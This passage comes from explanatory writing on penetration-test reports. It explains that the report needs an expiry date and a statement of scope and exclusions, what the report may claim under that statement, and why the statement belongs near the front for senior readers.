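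The model's name and the figures are invented, but a real team could fill in each item from its own logs. The report expires seven weeks after the snapshot, when, by the earlier estimate, there is about a 50% chance that a new vulnerability has affected the components. The manager who opens the report on 31 May can see at once that it has expired. The confirmed flaws may still be there, so the manager should ask the developers which ones they have fixed.

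With this statement, the report may claim that the team confirmed 12 findings in the material it examined and, apart from the five unresolved findings, found no other flaws of the listed types there. It may not claim that the payment service is secure, or that the company meets a requirement whose evidence was in one of the four unread policies.

The statement should appear near the front of the report. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) describes the executive summary as likely to be read by board members or senior managers, while specialists need the technical detail. If the refund server's exclusion is mentioned only in an appendix, the director who accepts the remaining risk may never learn that nobody tested it.
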